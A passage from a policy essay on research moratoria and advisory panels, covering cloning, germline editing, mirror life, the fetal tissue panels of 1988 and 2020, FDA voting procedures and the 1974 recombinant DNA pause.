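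Critics attacked the ban's time limit and narrow scope. RAFI, a campaign group that later became the ETC Group, objected that "a five year ban is no ban at all". It argued that the ban would expire at about the time commercial cloning became practical, leaving a new President and Congress to take the blame for whatever followed. Baptist Press, citing the Washington Post, emphasised that private clinics could still clone embryos if they did not implant them.

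Congress enacted none of the cloning bills that followed Dolly, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. The two sides in Congress could not agree about embryo research, the question the commission had avoided. The commission probably had to avoid it, because Clinton had rejected an earlier panel's advice on embryo research and the commissioners had three months. But its agreement could not help Congress resolve the dispute that was blocking a law. If Clinton's bill had passed that summer, it would have expired in mid-2002, just as the next presidential council was recommending its own moratorium.

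### Germline editing: one prohibition or several?

Since 2015, several international and American groups have taken positions on germline editing, and all have opposed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo for the time being. They have disagreed about whether to call this a moratorium.

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a moratorium on human germline editing in October 2015, while wider public debate took place (UN News, 2015). It did so because concerns about safety and ethics were "so far prevailing". But it also wrote that people should alter the human genome only for medical reasons and without changing their descendants, which would rule out germline editing permanently. For reproductive cloning, it saw no medical or ethical argument and wanted a ban. The committee thought consensus on the status of embryos was impossible, and it suggested encouraging the procedures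 that offend the fewest people, such as research on adult stem cells instead of embryonic ones.

A committee of the US National Academies was more permissive in 2017. It concluded that clinical trials of germline editing might be permissible in future, but only to prevent serious disease, where no reasonable alternative existed, and with strict oversight and follow-up over several generations. The organisers of an international summit in December 2015 had also required broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. The 2017 committee asked for continuing public participation instead of making consensus a precondition. Governments can arrange participation more easily than consensus, but participation doesn't give the public a way to refuse.

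In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The organisers of a second summit, meeting in Hong Kong that week, condemned his work but also called for "a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical use. The geneticist Eric Lander and others replied in Nature the following March by calling for a moratorium. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*, they suggested that countries voluntarily approve no clinical use for about five years. A country that wanted to go ahead after that would give public notice, consult other countries, spend about two years on debate, justify the use and establish broad societal support. They opposed an international ban as "too rigid".

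The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for a legally binding prohibition, thought the proposal was the minimum necessary and regretted that it did not go further. The British campaign Stop Designer Babies objected that the moratorium was a way to prepare the public to accept germline editing. The ethicist Hille Haker complained that it stated its outcome in advance, which she thought a moratorium should not do.

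The World Health Organization's expert committee, working on the same subject, avoided the word "moratorium". It advised the director-general that it would be "irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed" with clinical use. Asked why the committee had not called for a moratorium, one of its two heads said that "a vague moratorium" was not the answer. The Hastings Bioethics Forum essay on the 2019 call found this odd, since Lander and his co-authors had specified both the length and the conditions. The committee's own statement gave neither a length nor conditions. That July the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the committee's advice and said that regulators in all countries should not allow further work in the area until its implications had been properly considered. This is a moratorium with a vague end condition, although he did not use the word. When the committee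 published its full framework two years later, the Center for Genetics and Society's *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing* still asked why it had not endorsed a moratorium.

The American academies and Britain's Royal Society convened an international commission on germline editing, which reported in 2020. Its task was to describe a responsible path to clinical use in case a country decided to permit it, but not to consider whether any country should. It concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without causing unwanted ones. Even then, the first uses should be for serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having an unaffected child of their own. In 2023 the organisers of a third summit declared that germline editing "remains unacceptable at this time".

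In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations brought back the word "moratorium" and proposed a term of ten years, twice as long as Lander's, as the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025) gave three reasons: too little evidence of safety, few cases in which other treatments would be inadequate, and no global ethical consensus. The organisations also proposed stronger legal prohibitions and wanted to deny funding, academic recognition, equipment and materials to anyone who went ahead without approval. Their members develop treatments that edit a patient's own cells without affecting descendants, and they feared that a scandal over edited babies would damage confidence in their field. That interest may help explain why they were readier than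 earlier panels to ask for enforcement, though it doesn't make their safety argument wrong.

Six months later, after news of companies promoting germline editing, the same organisations restated their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). This time they wrote that editing must remain off-limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical justification and safety data across several generations. If these conditions are still unmet in 2035, the halt would have ended under the first statement but not under the second. In June 2026 the ISCT listed a press report that base editing, a more precise technique, had corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others, which supports the organisations' view of the risks.

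| Group | How it described the halt | Fixed term | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO committee, 2015 | Moratorium | None | Scientific agreement on safety, public debate |
| US National Academies, 2017 | Trials might be permissible later | None | Conditions on safety, need, oversight and follow-up |
| Lander and co-authors, 2019 | Moratorium | About five years | Notice, consultation, justification, societal consensus |
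| WHO committee, 2019 | "Irresponsible at this time" | None | Not specified |
| International commission, 2020 | No attempt until edits are reliable | None | Reliable edits, then a few serious diseases |
| Gene-therapy organisations, 2025 | Moratorium | Ten years | Governance, medical need, safety across generations |

These differences hardly matter to a clinic that wants to implant an edited embryo today, since every group opposes it and most countries with the necessary laboratories already forbid it. They would matter if the science improved. Suppose that in 2027 researchers showed that they could edit embryos without errors, and a couple who would certainly pass on a fatal disease asked for help. Under the 2017 and 2020 reports, a country could approve a trial for them once its regulator was satisfied. Under the 2019 proposal, whose five-year period has passed, the country would also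 have to hold a debate and find broad support. Under the 2025 proposal, the couple would have to wait until 2035. UNESCO's committee would still object to changing descendants, and the WHO committee's sentence does not settle the case.

Commenters on the Hastings Bioethics Forum essay argued over the same point. One thought the 2019 call merely repeated conditions the National Academies had already set, and asked what the word "moratorium" added. Landon Getz, who co-wrote the essay, replied that the National Academies had explained how to go ahead, whereas Lander and his co-authors had left open whether to go ahead at all. Getz was right, but a panel can leave that question open without using the word, as the WHO committee's sentence does. That sentence, however, gives governments no indication of how long to wait or whom to consult first.

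### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image versions, like a pair of gloves, and cells overwhelmingly use only one. Mirror life is a hypothetical organism that would use the other. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (RAND Corporation) that scientists might be able to create it in ten to thirty years. The worry is that immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, so it could spread unchecked.

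In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists warned in Science that mirror organisms "should not be created", even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, as quoted by ZME Science. Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* described the warning as a call for a moratorium. That description fits if researchers can get the evidence without making the organism, for example by testing how immune systems respond to harmless mirror molecules. But if only a living mirror bacterium could provide the evidence, they can never safely meet the condition, and the moratorium amounts to a permanent ban. Elizabeth Blackburn made a similar objection to the cloning moratorium in 2002, but the possible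 harm here is far greater.

The agreement spread quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that a German government advisory committee on biological safety had reviewed the scientists' analysis that year and supported its main findings. It also reported that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agreed that nobody should create mirror bacteria. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reported that UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells and that two foundations had refused to fund such work. Specialists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from KZ24.news.

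Scientists have not agreed on how early to stop research that could lead to mirror life. Mirror versions of single molecules are useful and not very dangerous, and few people want to prohibit them. The mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins, is a step between these molecules and a living mirror cell. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, some scientists regard building one as a step too close to mirror life for little benefit, while others see a useful tool that is still far from a cell. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of a later warning whose company works on mirror proteins, argued that the line should be well short of the dangerous organism, because if it is just before the final step, even a small violation puts the world at risk. However, an earlier line would stop more useful research.

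Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, proposed starting with a moratorium on research that explicitly aims to create mirror cells. Researchers could then debate the rest at conferences. The proposal is uncontroversial largely because nobody is known to be doing such research, so no laboratory would have to stop. Extending the moratorium to mirror ribosomes would affect groups that study ribosomes for other reasons. Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, but he could accept it if the researchers never put it into a cell.

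The US National Academies, by contrast, did not seek consensus. They held a two-day workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, whose advisory committee consists of eleven of the scientists behind the 2024 warning. In the published proceedings, the rapporteurs attributed each point to the person who made it and cautioned that the list was not a consensus. One speaker thought that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Another wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence, while a third thought it too early to identify measures to reduce the risk. A fourth emphasised how much evidence was missing and how far views about the threat differed. A consensus text would probably have reduced these remarks to a recommendation for further discussion of milestones. The workshop recorded the disagreement more fully, but produced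 no recommendation that a government could adopt.

Those who do make recommendations disagree about the order of the steps. The Carnegie Endowment would begin with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, and regulate the underlying technologies only after more debate. At a 2026 meeting in Geneva, Gérard Escher preferred a few narrow red lines to sweeping global frameworks (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026). In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to work on laws and treaties, which take years, alongside its other measures. They argue that there would be few reliable early signs, and that containment might already be impossible when the first experiment succeeded (summarised in Homeland Security News Wire, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*). If they are right, a moratorium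 on deliberate attempts would not be enough, because others could still develop most of what an attempt requires. According to the United Nations University, a UN scientific advisory board has called for a global forum to define the red lines.

### Can people agree on what to do but not on why?

In *Deciding Together* (1995), the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno treated moral consensus as something a group works out while solving a practical problem, rather than the discovery of a theory its members already share. The experience of Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who worked with a US commission on research subjects in the 1970s, supports this. They reported that its members often agreed about what researchers could do in a particular case but disagreed when they explained why.

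In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for decisions that people accept for different reasons while leaving the deeper question open. Nobody has to see their fundamental beliefs officially rejected, and Sunstein thought courts and democracies depended on such agreements. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend them when a disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and the practical problem is urgent. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example, and propose that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its distant dangers cooperate on policies that both support.

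The 1997 report fits this description fairly well. The commissioners agreed on a law and on one reason for it, and left the other reasons open. They may not have needed to stop there. Five years later, all seventeen members of the President's Council on Bioethics wanted a permanent ban on reproductive cloning, for reasons that went beyond safety. The two panels had different members, appointed by different Presidents, so this doesn't prove that the 1997 commissioners could have agreed on more, but a panel that stops at the first reason everyone accepts won't learn whether its members agree on others.

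An agreement of this kind also gives little guidance when circumstances change. If animal experiments had made cloning safe by 2000, the 1997 commission would have had to start the moral argument over. Sunstein saw leaving such questions open as an advantage because it allows a society's views to develop. That works for a court, which will hear another case, but a temporary advisory panel may no longer exist when the reason for its recommendation stops applying.

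Sunstein distinguished these agreements from ones in which people share a principle but disagree about particular cases. The debate over mirror life is of the second kind. Nearly everyone in it opposes making a mirror bacterium, mostly for the same reason, but they disagree about which experiments come too close. Leaving the reasons open does not help here, because they disagree about what to do. In practice, a panel can either adopt the part that everyone accepts, as Fady suggested, or have someone decide the rest by another method, such as a vote.

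### When does consensus mislead?

Stix and Maas assume that experts influence policy more when they present a united front. In nanotechnology, they write, a public quarrel in 2003 between two leading figures, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, may have set the field back, whereas agreement among scientists helped produce the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Two or three examples can't show that unity caused the difference, but many panels share the assumption.

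*Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), by the philosopher John Beatty and the political theorist Alfred Moore, argues that expecting experts to be unanimous damages their deliberation and tempts them to hide their disagreements. In their view, a panel earns its authority from the quality of its discussion, and a minority that others have to take seriously is evidence that the discussion was real. They recommend that members jointly accept a statement as the panel's position, even if some still disagree with it, and report how much agreement there was.

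By this standard, the German council's 2004 opinion does better than the American report of 1997. The German council agreed on one sentence and printed the names of the members who held each position, although it did not explain why the twelve supporters of research had accepted that sentence. The American commission could have kept its recommendation and added how many commissioners thought cloning would be wrong even if it were safe, but that would have weakened the unanimity that Clinton emphasised. The germline panels could likewise have reported how many members wanted to decide only how to proceed and how many were undecided about whether to proceed at all. A committee could call editing "irresponsible at this time" whether all of its members or none of them expected to permit it eventually.

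Miriam Solomon, a philosopher of science, doubts that consensus is a good goal even for factual questions. In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), she examined the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health held from the 1970s. She found that they tended to take place after specialists had largely agreed, so they could publicise a conclusion but did little to reach it. She has also argued that group discussion can suppress what individual members know, and that dissent is often useful because it keeps different lines of research going.

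The first criticism applies to the 1997 commission. Hardly anybody thought in February 1997 that cloning people was safe, so the government learned little from the commission's safety finding. The useful part of the commission's work was turning that finding into a law with a time limit and a review. Similarly, the least controversial part of the germline statements since 2015 has been their shared judgment that editing isn't ready.

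Solomon's second criticism matters more for mirror life, which nobody has ever observed. The thirty-eight scientists chose to sign the warning, and people who doubted the danger had no reason to join them. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, pointed out in BBC Science Focus that short mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should still work. If funders treated the question as closed, nobody would pay for the research that could show whether he is right, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants to test both points without making mirror bacteria.

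But a panel's members don't have to agree on how likely disaster is to recommend unanimously against creating mirror bacteria, and the panel could report their disagreement in full. If Perrin is right, the world loses an organism with few known uses by refraining, but if he is wrong and someone builds one, the harm may be irreversible. This argument is weaker for germline editing, where a mistaken halt would leave some couples without the only treatment that could give them a healthy child of their own. It is also weaker for the mirror ribosome, because a ban could stop useful work, so members' estimates of the danger would affect which work they chose to ban.

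## How much depends on the members, the question and the order of voting?

Fetal tissue has divided American advisers much as embryos have, because most of the tissue that researchers use comes from abortions. In 1988 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, voted eighteen to three that transplanting fetal tissue into patients was acceptable policy. In 2020 an ethics board voted against funding thirteen of fourteen projects that used it. The results differed partly because different officials had chosen the members, and partly because the two groups answered different questions under different rules.

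### The 1988 panel

Fetal cells grow quickly, and animal experiments had suggested that transplanting them might help people with Parkinson's disease. In 1987 NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, could have approved a first experiment himself, but he expected controversy and asked his superiors at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for approval. In March 1988, Assistant Secretary Robert Windom withheld approval for this and all similar experiments with tissue from induced abortions until outside advisers had considered ten questions and NIH had reviewed its position.

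In *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*, Childress, a member of the panel, describes how NIH chose its twenty-one members. NIH took nominations from members of Congress, officials and interested organisations. It picked Arlin Adams, a retired federal judge, as chairman and considered him ideal because he was a Republican who opposed abortion. After lobbying on behalf of abortion opponents, it also appointed the lawyer James Bopp, the theologian James Burtchaell and the psychologist Daniel Robinson. Supporters of the research worried about these strong opponents, while critics of the research thought the panel as a whole was biased in favour of it.

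The panel met on six days between September and December. It answered the first question by saying that the tissue's origin in abortions was morally relevant, but that using it was "acceptable public policy" because abortion was legal and the medical goals were significant. Some of the eighteen who voted for this answer saw nothing wrong with abortion. Others thought abortion was wrong but considered the later use of the tissue a separate matter, just as surgeons can transplant a murder victim's organs without approving of murder. To keep abortion and donation separate, the panel wanted a woman to decide on an abortion before anyone mentioned donation, and it opposed paying her or letting her choose the recipient. The closest vote, seventeen to three with one abstention, was on whether her consent was enough.

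David Bleich, a rabbi and law professor, dissented because he thought no safeguards could prevent every additional abortion. Bopp and Burtchaell argued that researchers who relied on abortion clinics for tissue became complicit after the fact. They brought their long dissent to the second meeting, while the majority had drafted only short answers with little justification. The panel then held a third meeting, largely so the majority could write out its reasons. Robinson added a dissenting letter.

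A standing committee that advised NIH's director endorsed the report unanimously, although some of its members thought abortion immoral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Backs Use of Fetal Tissue* (1988). The Reagan administration left office without acting on the report. In November 1989 the new Secretary of HHS, Louis Sullivan, extended the moratorium indefinitely. He argued that the chance to help patients would lead some undecided women to have abortions, and that private money could still pay for the research.

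Windom's moratorium had a condition for ending it, and the advisers had done their part in meeting it. Sullivan's extension had neither an end date nor a condition, so it was a moratorium only in name. Fletcher (1992), in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*, reports that officials preferred "indefinite" to "permanent" partly because a permanent prohibition would have required formal rule-making and public comment, and opponents could have challenged it more easily in court. In July 1991 the House of Representatives passed a bill to lift the moratorium, but the vote was sixteen short of the number needed to override a presidential veto. The moratorium was still in force when Fletcher wrote.

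### The 2020 board

The second group reviewed individual projects. HHS (2020) announced in February that it would create a board of fifteen, with at least one lawyer, one ethicist, one practising physician and one theologian, and with scientists making up between a third and a half of the members. The Secretary, Alex Azar, appointed all fifteen. The board had one planned meeting, on 31 July, and the public learned the members' names that morning, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The schedule in the Federal Register (2020) allowed sixty-five minutes in public and five hours in private, or about twenty minutes of private discussion for each of the fourteen proposals, all of which had already passed scientific review.

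Members had two choices, to recommend that Azar withhold funds on ethical grounds or that he not withhold them, and a simple majority decided. NIH's *Report of the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board* (2020) lists the votes on each proposal:

| Withhold funds | Do not withhold | Number of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 14 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 3 | 2 (one member had a conflict of interest) |
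| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 |

The usual complaints were that applicants had not shown why they needed fetal tissue, how much they would use, or that the consent forms were adequate. The one successful proposal would use tissue already in storage and might make fetal tissue unnecessary in similar later work.

Two members dissented from the results as a whole. They wrote that most of the board had publicly opposed fetal tissue research of any type, and that the purpose was to block as many projects as possible. They also pointed out that some applicants were answering an NIH call for new kinds of laboratory mice that did not need fetal tissue, and that the call required scientists to compare these mice with the existing kind that did. They thought refusing these projects would delay the replacement of fetal tissue. Some other members said they would support certain projects if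 the applicants removed the part that used fetal tissue, but the ballot did not include this option.

The board's vote was more than advice, because by law the Secretary could withhold money on ethical grounds only if a majority of the board recommended it, or if he found that a recommendation in favour of a project was arbitrary and capricious. The thirteen votes allowed Azar to refuse funding but did not oblige him to. To fund those projects, however, he would have had to overrule a board he had convened himself, as the Washington Post's Amy Goldstein noted (Goldstein (2020), in *Trump fetal tissue ethics board urges rejection of nearly all research proposals*). The bill the House passed in 1991 contained a similar rule, which would have stopped officials from blocking transplant research on their own authority. Such a rule protects research only if those officials do not choose the board.

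### How much of the difference was membership?

In a letter to Azar, the California Attorney General (2020) and other state officials counted at least ten of the fifteen members as opponents of abortion, fetal tissue research or both. They contrasted this with the federal requirement that advisory committees be fairly balanced. Research organisations, in a letter that AAMC (2020) published, also thought the result reflected "a pre-determined objective". In the National Catholic Register's *Pro-Lifers Hail HHS Ethics Board’s Findings Against Fetal Tissue Research*, supporters called the ethical review long overdue.

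The votes show that membership mattered, but not for every proposal. Suppose the board had exactly ten opponents and five other members. Six proposals received at least thirteen votes to withhold funds, so at least three of the five other members must have rejected each of them, even if all ten opponents did too. Most of the five may have favoured each of the other seven rejected proposals. At least four of the ten opponents voted for the proposal that passed.

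Counting opponents of abortion is an imperfect way to predict votes on research. A count in 1988 would have included Adams, but he supported federal funding because he thought privately funded researchers would otherwise work without supervision or guidelines.

Too many other things differed between 1988 and 2020 to attribute the contrast to membership alone:

| | 1988 panel | 2020 board |
|---|---|---|
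| Appointed by | NIH, which had asked to do the research | The Secretary of HHS |
| Type of research | Transplants into patients | Other research, mostly in the laboratory |
| Question | Ten general questions, with freedom to propose rules | Withhold funds from this project, or not? |
| Time | Six days, in public | One day, mostly in private |
| Main result | 18–3 in favour, with guidelines | Against 13 of 14 projects |

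The 2020 board had no say over transplants for treatment, because a separate law covered them. By then scientists also had alternatives that did not exist in 1988, such as stem cells made from adult tissue, so a member could reasonably ask for a stronger justification. The 1988 panel might have rejected some of the same applications, because it wanted the decision to donate kept firmly separate from the decision to have an abortion, and several of the 2020 consent forms did not state that the two were separate.

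The 2020 votes are better evidence of how the question affects the result than of how the members do, because the same fifteen people gave one proposal nine votes and two others none on the same day. Isolating the effect of membership would require two panels with different members to answer the same question under the same rules, which almost never happens with government appointments.

### The 2004 changes to the President's Council

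Officials can also change a panel's membership after it has voted. In early 2004 Elizabeth Blackburn and William May, two of the seven members who had supported research cloning, left the President's Council on Bioethics. *Passing on the Right* (2004), an article critical of the council, describes Blackburn as dismissed. The chairman, Leon Kass, said that May, who was seventy-six, had "expressed a desire not to continue" and would serve as a consultant. May told the Baltimore Sun that leaving had not been his choice.

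Blackburn replied in the Washington Post that the council's "full range" of views had become narrower. She and Janet Rowley, who remained a member, published a critique of the council's work on stem cells, and newspapers reported their complaint that it had skewed the facts. Kass denied in the Post that the council played politics with science. Gilbert Meilaender defended it in the Weekly Standard by criticising its predecessors, which he thought had tried to reserve bioethical questions for a few experts and keep them away from elected politicians. Both sides were therefore objecting to a narrowed debate, but the critics meant the range of opinion among the council's members, while Meilaender meant the range of people who could take part in deciding.

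The departures came too late to affect the 2002 recommendation, but they removed two of the most likely dissenters from the council's later decisions. If the remaining members had voted again in the same way, the result would have been ten to five instead of ten to seven. Kass had said in 2001 that he would neither stack the council to force a consensus nor settle for the lowest common denominator, and would let the debate develop. Even when a chairman lets every member speak, the debate can narrow if someone else chooses the members.

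The disagreement about May's wishes doesn't settle whether the White House removed him for his opinions. An official could replace two members for ordinary reasons, and both could happen to be on the same side. But the remaining members couldn't be sure of the reason either, and those who wanted to stay might have become more cautious about dissenting in public.

### How the question can shape the answer

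Most of Windom's ten questions were about the connection between fetal tissue and abortion. He asked, for example, whether using the tissue would encourage women to have abortions, and whether asking for their consent would be an illegal inducement. Only two were about whether the research was scientifically ready. The questions had come from his staff, who had consulted three academic bioethicists.

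Patricia King, a law professor on the panel, argued in a commentary on Childress's account that these questions had narrowed its work. She would rather have asked, "Under what circumstances, if any, should the federal government support" the research? The panel might then have explained how people with opposed views of the fetus could support the same rule. Someone who regards the fetus as part of the woman's body would ask for her consent because the tissue is hers, and someone who regards it as a person could also ask for her consent, because relatives normally decide what happens to the dead. King thought the panel had found agreement but had not persuaded its readers, because it had not explained how the members reached it.

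The first answer also caused trouble because it combined two claims. Eighteen members agreed both that the source of the tissue was morally relevant and that using the tissue was acceptable, but Sullivan cited their agreement on the first claim as support for his moratorium. The three who voted against the answer all opposed the research. If the panel had voted on the two claims separately, Sullivan could not so easily have quoted one without the other. Some members later regretted choosing the phrase "acceptable public policy" instead of "ethically acceptable". They had weakened the wording to gain more votes, but this gained them little, since the minority often voted against the weaker wording anyway. Windom's successor, James Mason, then used the phrase to claim that ethics had not been central to their view.

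### Who has to justify what?

Panels often have to answer without enough evidence, and the result then depends on which side has to prove its case. In 1988 nobody could show whether fetal tissue transplants would lead to more abortions. The majority pointed out that women had been able to donate the tissue for other research for thirty years, with no sign of an increase. They added that some increase would not be decisive, because governments build roads and bridges knowing that some people will die. Bleich thought an increase was certain and the medical benefits distant. Mason said he would oppose funding "if just one additional fetus were lost". No study could rule out a single additional abortion, so under his standard the supporters could never prove their case.

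The President's Council on Bioethics discussed the same problem on the morning of 20 June 2002, according to the session transcript, *Human Cloning 11* (2002). Rowley objected to a draft chapter that put the burden of persuasion on people who wanted to do research cloning. The research was legal when privately funded, she said, so those who wanted to ban it should have to justify the change. Kass agreed that Americans are generally free to act unless there is a serious public harm, but said the chapter was about moral persuasion. Meilaender replied that scientists had barely begun this research, so opponents would not be taking away a long-established freedom.

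Michael Sandel wanted to stop discussing the burden of proof. He said it was a legal concept for convicting criminals, and that everyone in a moral argument would assign it to the other side. Rebecca Dresser pointed out that civil cases have a burden of proof too. She thought that if embryos deserved special respect, researchers who wanted to create them should have to show extremely good reasons.

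Sandel was right that a burden of proof cannot settle which moral argument is better. But a panel still needs one to make a recommendation, because it must recommend something even if neither side has convinced it. Rowley's default was the existing law and Dresser's was the moral status of the embryo, so better arguments about the benefits of cloning would not have resolved their disagreement.

Later that morning Kass tried to put a burden of proof on both sides. People who feared harm should show that it was likely and serious, and people who promised benefits had to do more than "wave the flag". This is fairer, but it leaves open what to do if both sides fail. Under a moratorium it also favours the opponents because, if Blackburn was right about where the evidence had to come from, supporters would have to prove the value of research they could not do.

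In the 2020 review, applicants had to explain why no alternative would work, describe how they had looked for one, and justify the amount of tissue. Members who disagreed about the science could therefore vote against a project simply because its literature review was thin. If the review had instead required opponents to name a workable alternative, some of the closer votes might have gone the other way.

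### Voting in turn or all at once

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on specific questions about difficult drugs and medical devices, such as whether a drug is safe. Until 2007, members of its drug committees voted aloud one after another. From 30 July that year, they raised their hands at the same time, then each stated their vote for the record and could explain it. The agency said it was concerned that early votes would influence later ones. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, attribute the change partly to years of criticism that the FDA was too close to drug companies.

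When panel members vote in turn, later members may follow earlier votes instead of their own judgment. Economists call this herding, and it can happen even if every member is honest and sensible. Suppose eleven members vote on whether a drug is safe, and each has a private judgment with a 70% chance of being correct. The first two think it is safe and vote yes. The third thinks it is not, but reasons that two judgments outweigh one, and also votes yes. The fourth member learns nothing new from that vote and so is in the same position as the third, as is everyone after. If members reason this way and follow their own judgment when the evidence is balanced, the majority will be wrong about 16% of the time. If all eleven vote at once on their own judgments, it will be wrong about 8% of the time.

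Herding is hard to detect in real votes because experts who look at the same data may agree for good reasons. Newham and Midjord fitted a model to more than 10,000 votes by FDA advisers. In the model, each question has a correct answer that nobody can observe, and each member receives private information about it. They used the 2007 change to separate herding from other causes of agreement.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* covers 563 meetings on drugs and devices from 1999 to 2016. About 45% of the questions ended in unanimous votes when members voted in turn, and 26% did after the committees switched to simultaneous voting. (Urfalino and Costa also found 45%, or seventeen of thirty-eight, in a smaller set of votes.) But the researchers attribute most of the fall to the discussion before the vote. After the switch, committee members covered a wider range of topics, spoke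 for more equal lengths of time and asked each other more questions. When the researchers controlled for the diversity of the discussion, the direct effect of the voting method shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that members who can't hear other people's votes before casting their own have more reason to ask for their opinions during the discussion.

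The drugs that committees recommended under the new method were also less likely to leave the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, or to need a severe warning later. Committees recommended a slightly higher proportion of drugs than before, so greater strictness does not explain the improvement.

These findings compare the years before and after 2007, so other changes could explain part of the difference. Urfalino and Costa mention that, at about the same time, the FDA made it harder for experts with financial ties to drug companies to serve. New members with fewer ties to the industry might have disagreed more often under either method. Drugs approved more recently have also had less time for problems to appear.

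*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined one panel on heart devices from 1997 to 2005, where seating determined who spoke and voted first. Members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn (P = 0.0058) or all at once (P = 0.045). These P-values show how unlikely the pattern would be if seating had no effect, not how large the effect was. The result seems to contradict herding, in which later voters tend to join the majority, but the study excluded unanimous votes, where herding would be most common. Early speakers may have shaped the majority's view before anyone voted, which voting all at once would not prevent.

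### From drug votes to moratoria

The herding model, like Condorcet's jury theorem, assumes that a question has a correct answer. Simultaneous voting is therefore a sensible precaution for the factual questions behind a moratorium, such as whether animal studies are adequate. On a moral question, a member who follows the others may be giving in to pressure instead of learning from them.

A choice among permission, a moratorium and a ban also differs from a yes-or-no vote because later voters can use earlier votes tactically. The council was divided, with seven members for permission, three for a moratorium and seven for a ban. If members voted aloud in turn and the supporters of a ban went last, those supporters could tie with permission by voting for a ban, or defeat it by voting for a moratorium. If they chose the moratorium, the record would show ten votes for it, seven for permission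 and none for a ban. If the supporters of permission went last and compromised in the same way, the record would show ten votes for the moratorium, seven for a ban and none for permission. The panel would recommend the same policy both times, but a government would draw opposite conclusions about what its experts would accept next. Voting simultaneously removes this distortion, although members can still guess how others will vote.

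The FDA's other official reason for the change was that members voting aloud could add comments that altered the meaning of the question, so later members were no longer answering the same one. This problem may be even greater for moratoria, since members of the 2002 council meant different things by "moratorium". A panel can first settle the wording, including the moratorium's length and expiry rule, then vote silently and let members explain their votes afterwards.

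The finding about discussion is probably the most useful for other panels, though it may be weaker for those that meet for months. FDA committees usually meet for a day, so members may not learn a colleague's opinion until the vote, whereas members of the President's Council already knew most of each other's views.

The FDA kept voting public because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion (FDA). Urfalino and Costa note that hardly anyone involved proposed secret ballots, although these might have protected members from pressure by drug companies. They recall that Jeremy Bentham generally favoured open voting because public opinion keeps voters honest, but made an exception where it exposes them to pressure from particular interests. Members of a panel on a moratorium may need the official who appointed them to reappoint them. A panel could protect them by publishing vote totals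 without names, but the public could not then see whether the members who left were the ones who had disagreed.

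## What became of research pauses that experts called for?

Congress never enacted the four-year cloning moratorium proposed in 2002, but other pauses did take effect. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 and again in 2012, and the US government stopped funding certain virus research in 2014 and in 2025. A proposal to keep genetically engineered organisms out of the wild failed in October 2025, reportedly by one vote.

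### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 biologists who had learned to splice DNA from different organisms asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, convened a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology the following April to discuss the Academy's response, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The meeting led to a letter with eleven signatures, which *Science* published on 26 July 1974.

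In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". One type involved animal tumour viruses, and the other could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, as TIME's *DOOMSDAY* explains. The signatories did not ask for a halt to other recombinant work. "Some resolution" was a vague condition, but they also proposed meeting it through an international conference on the hazards and how to contain them.

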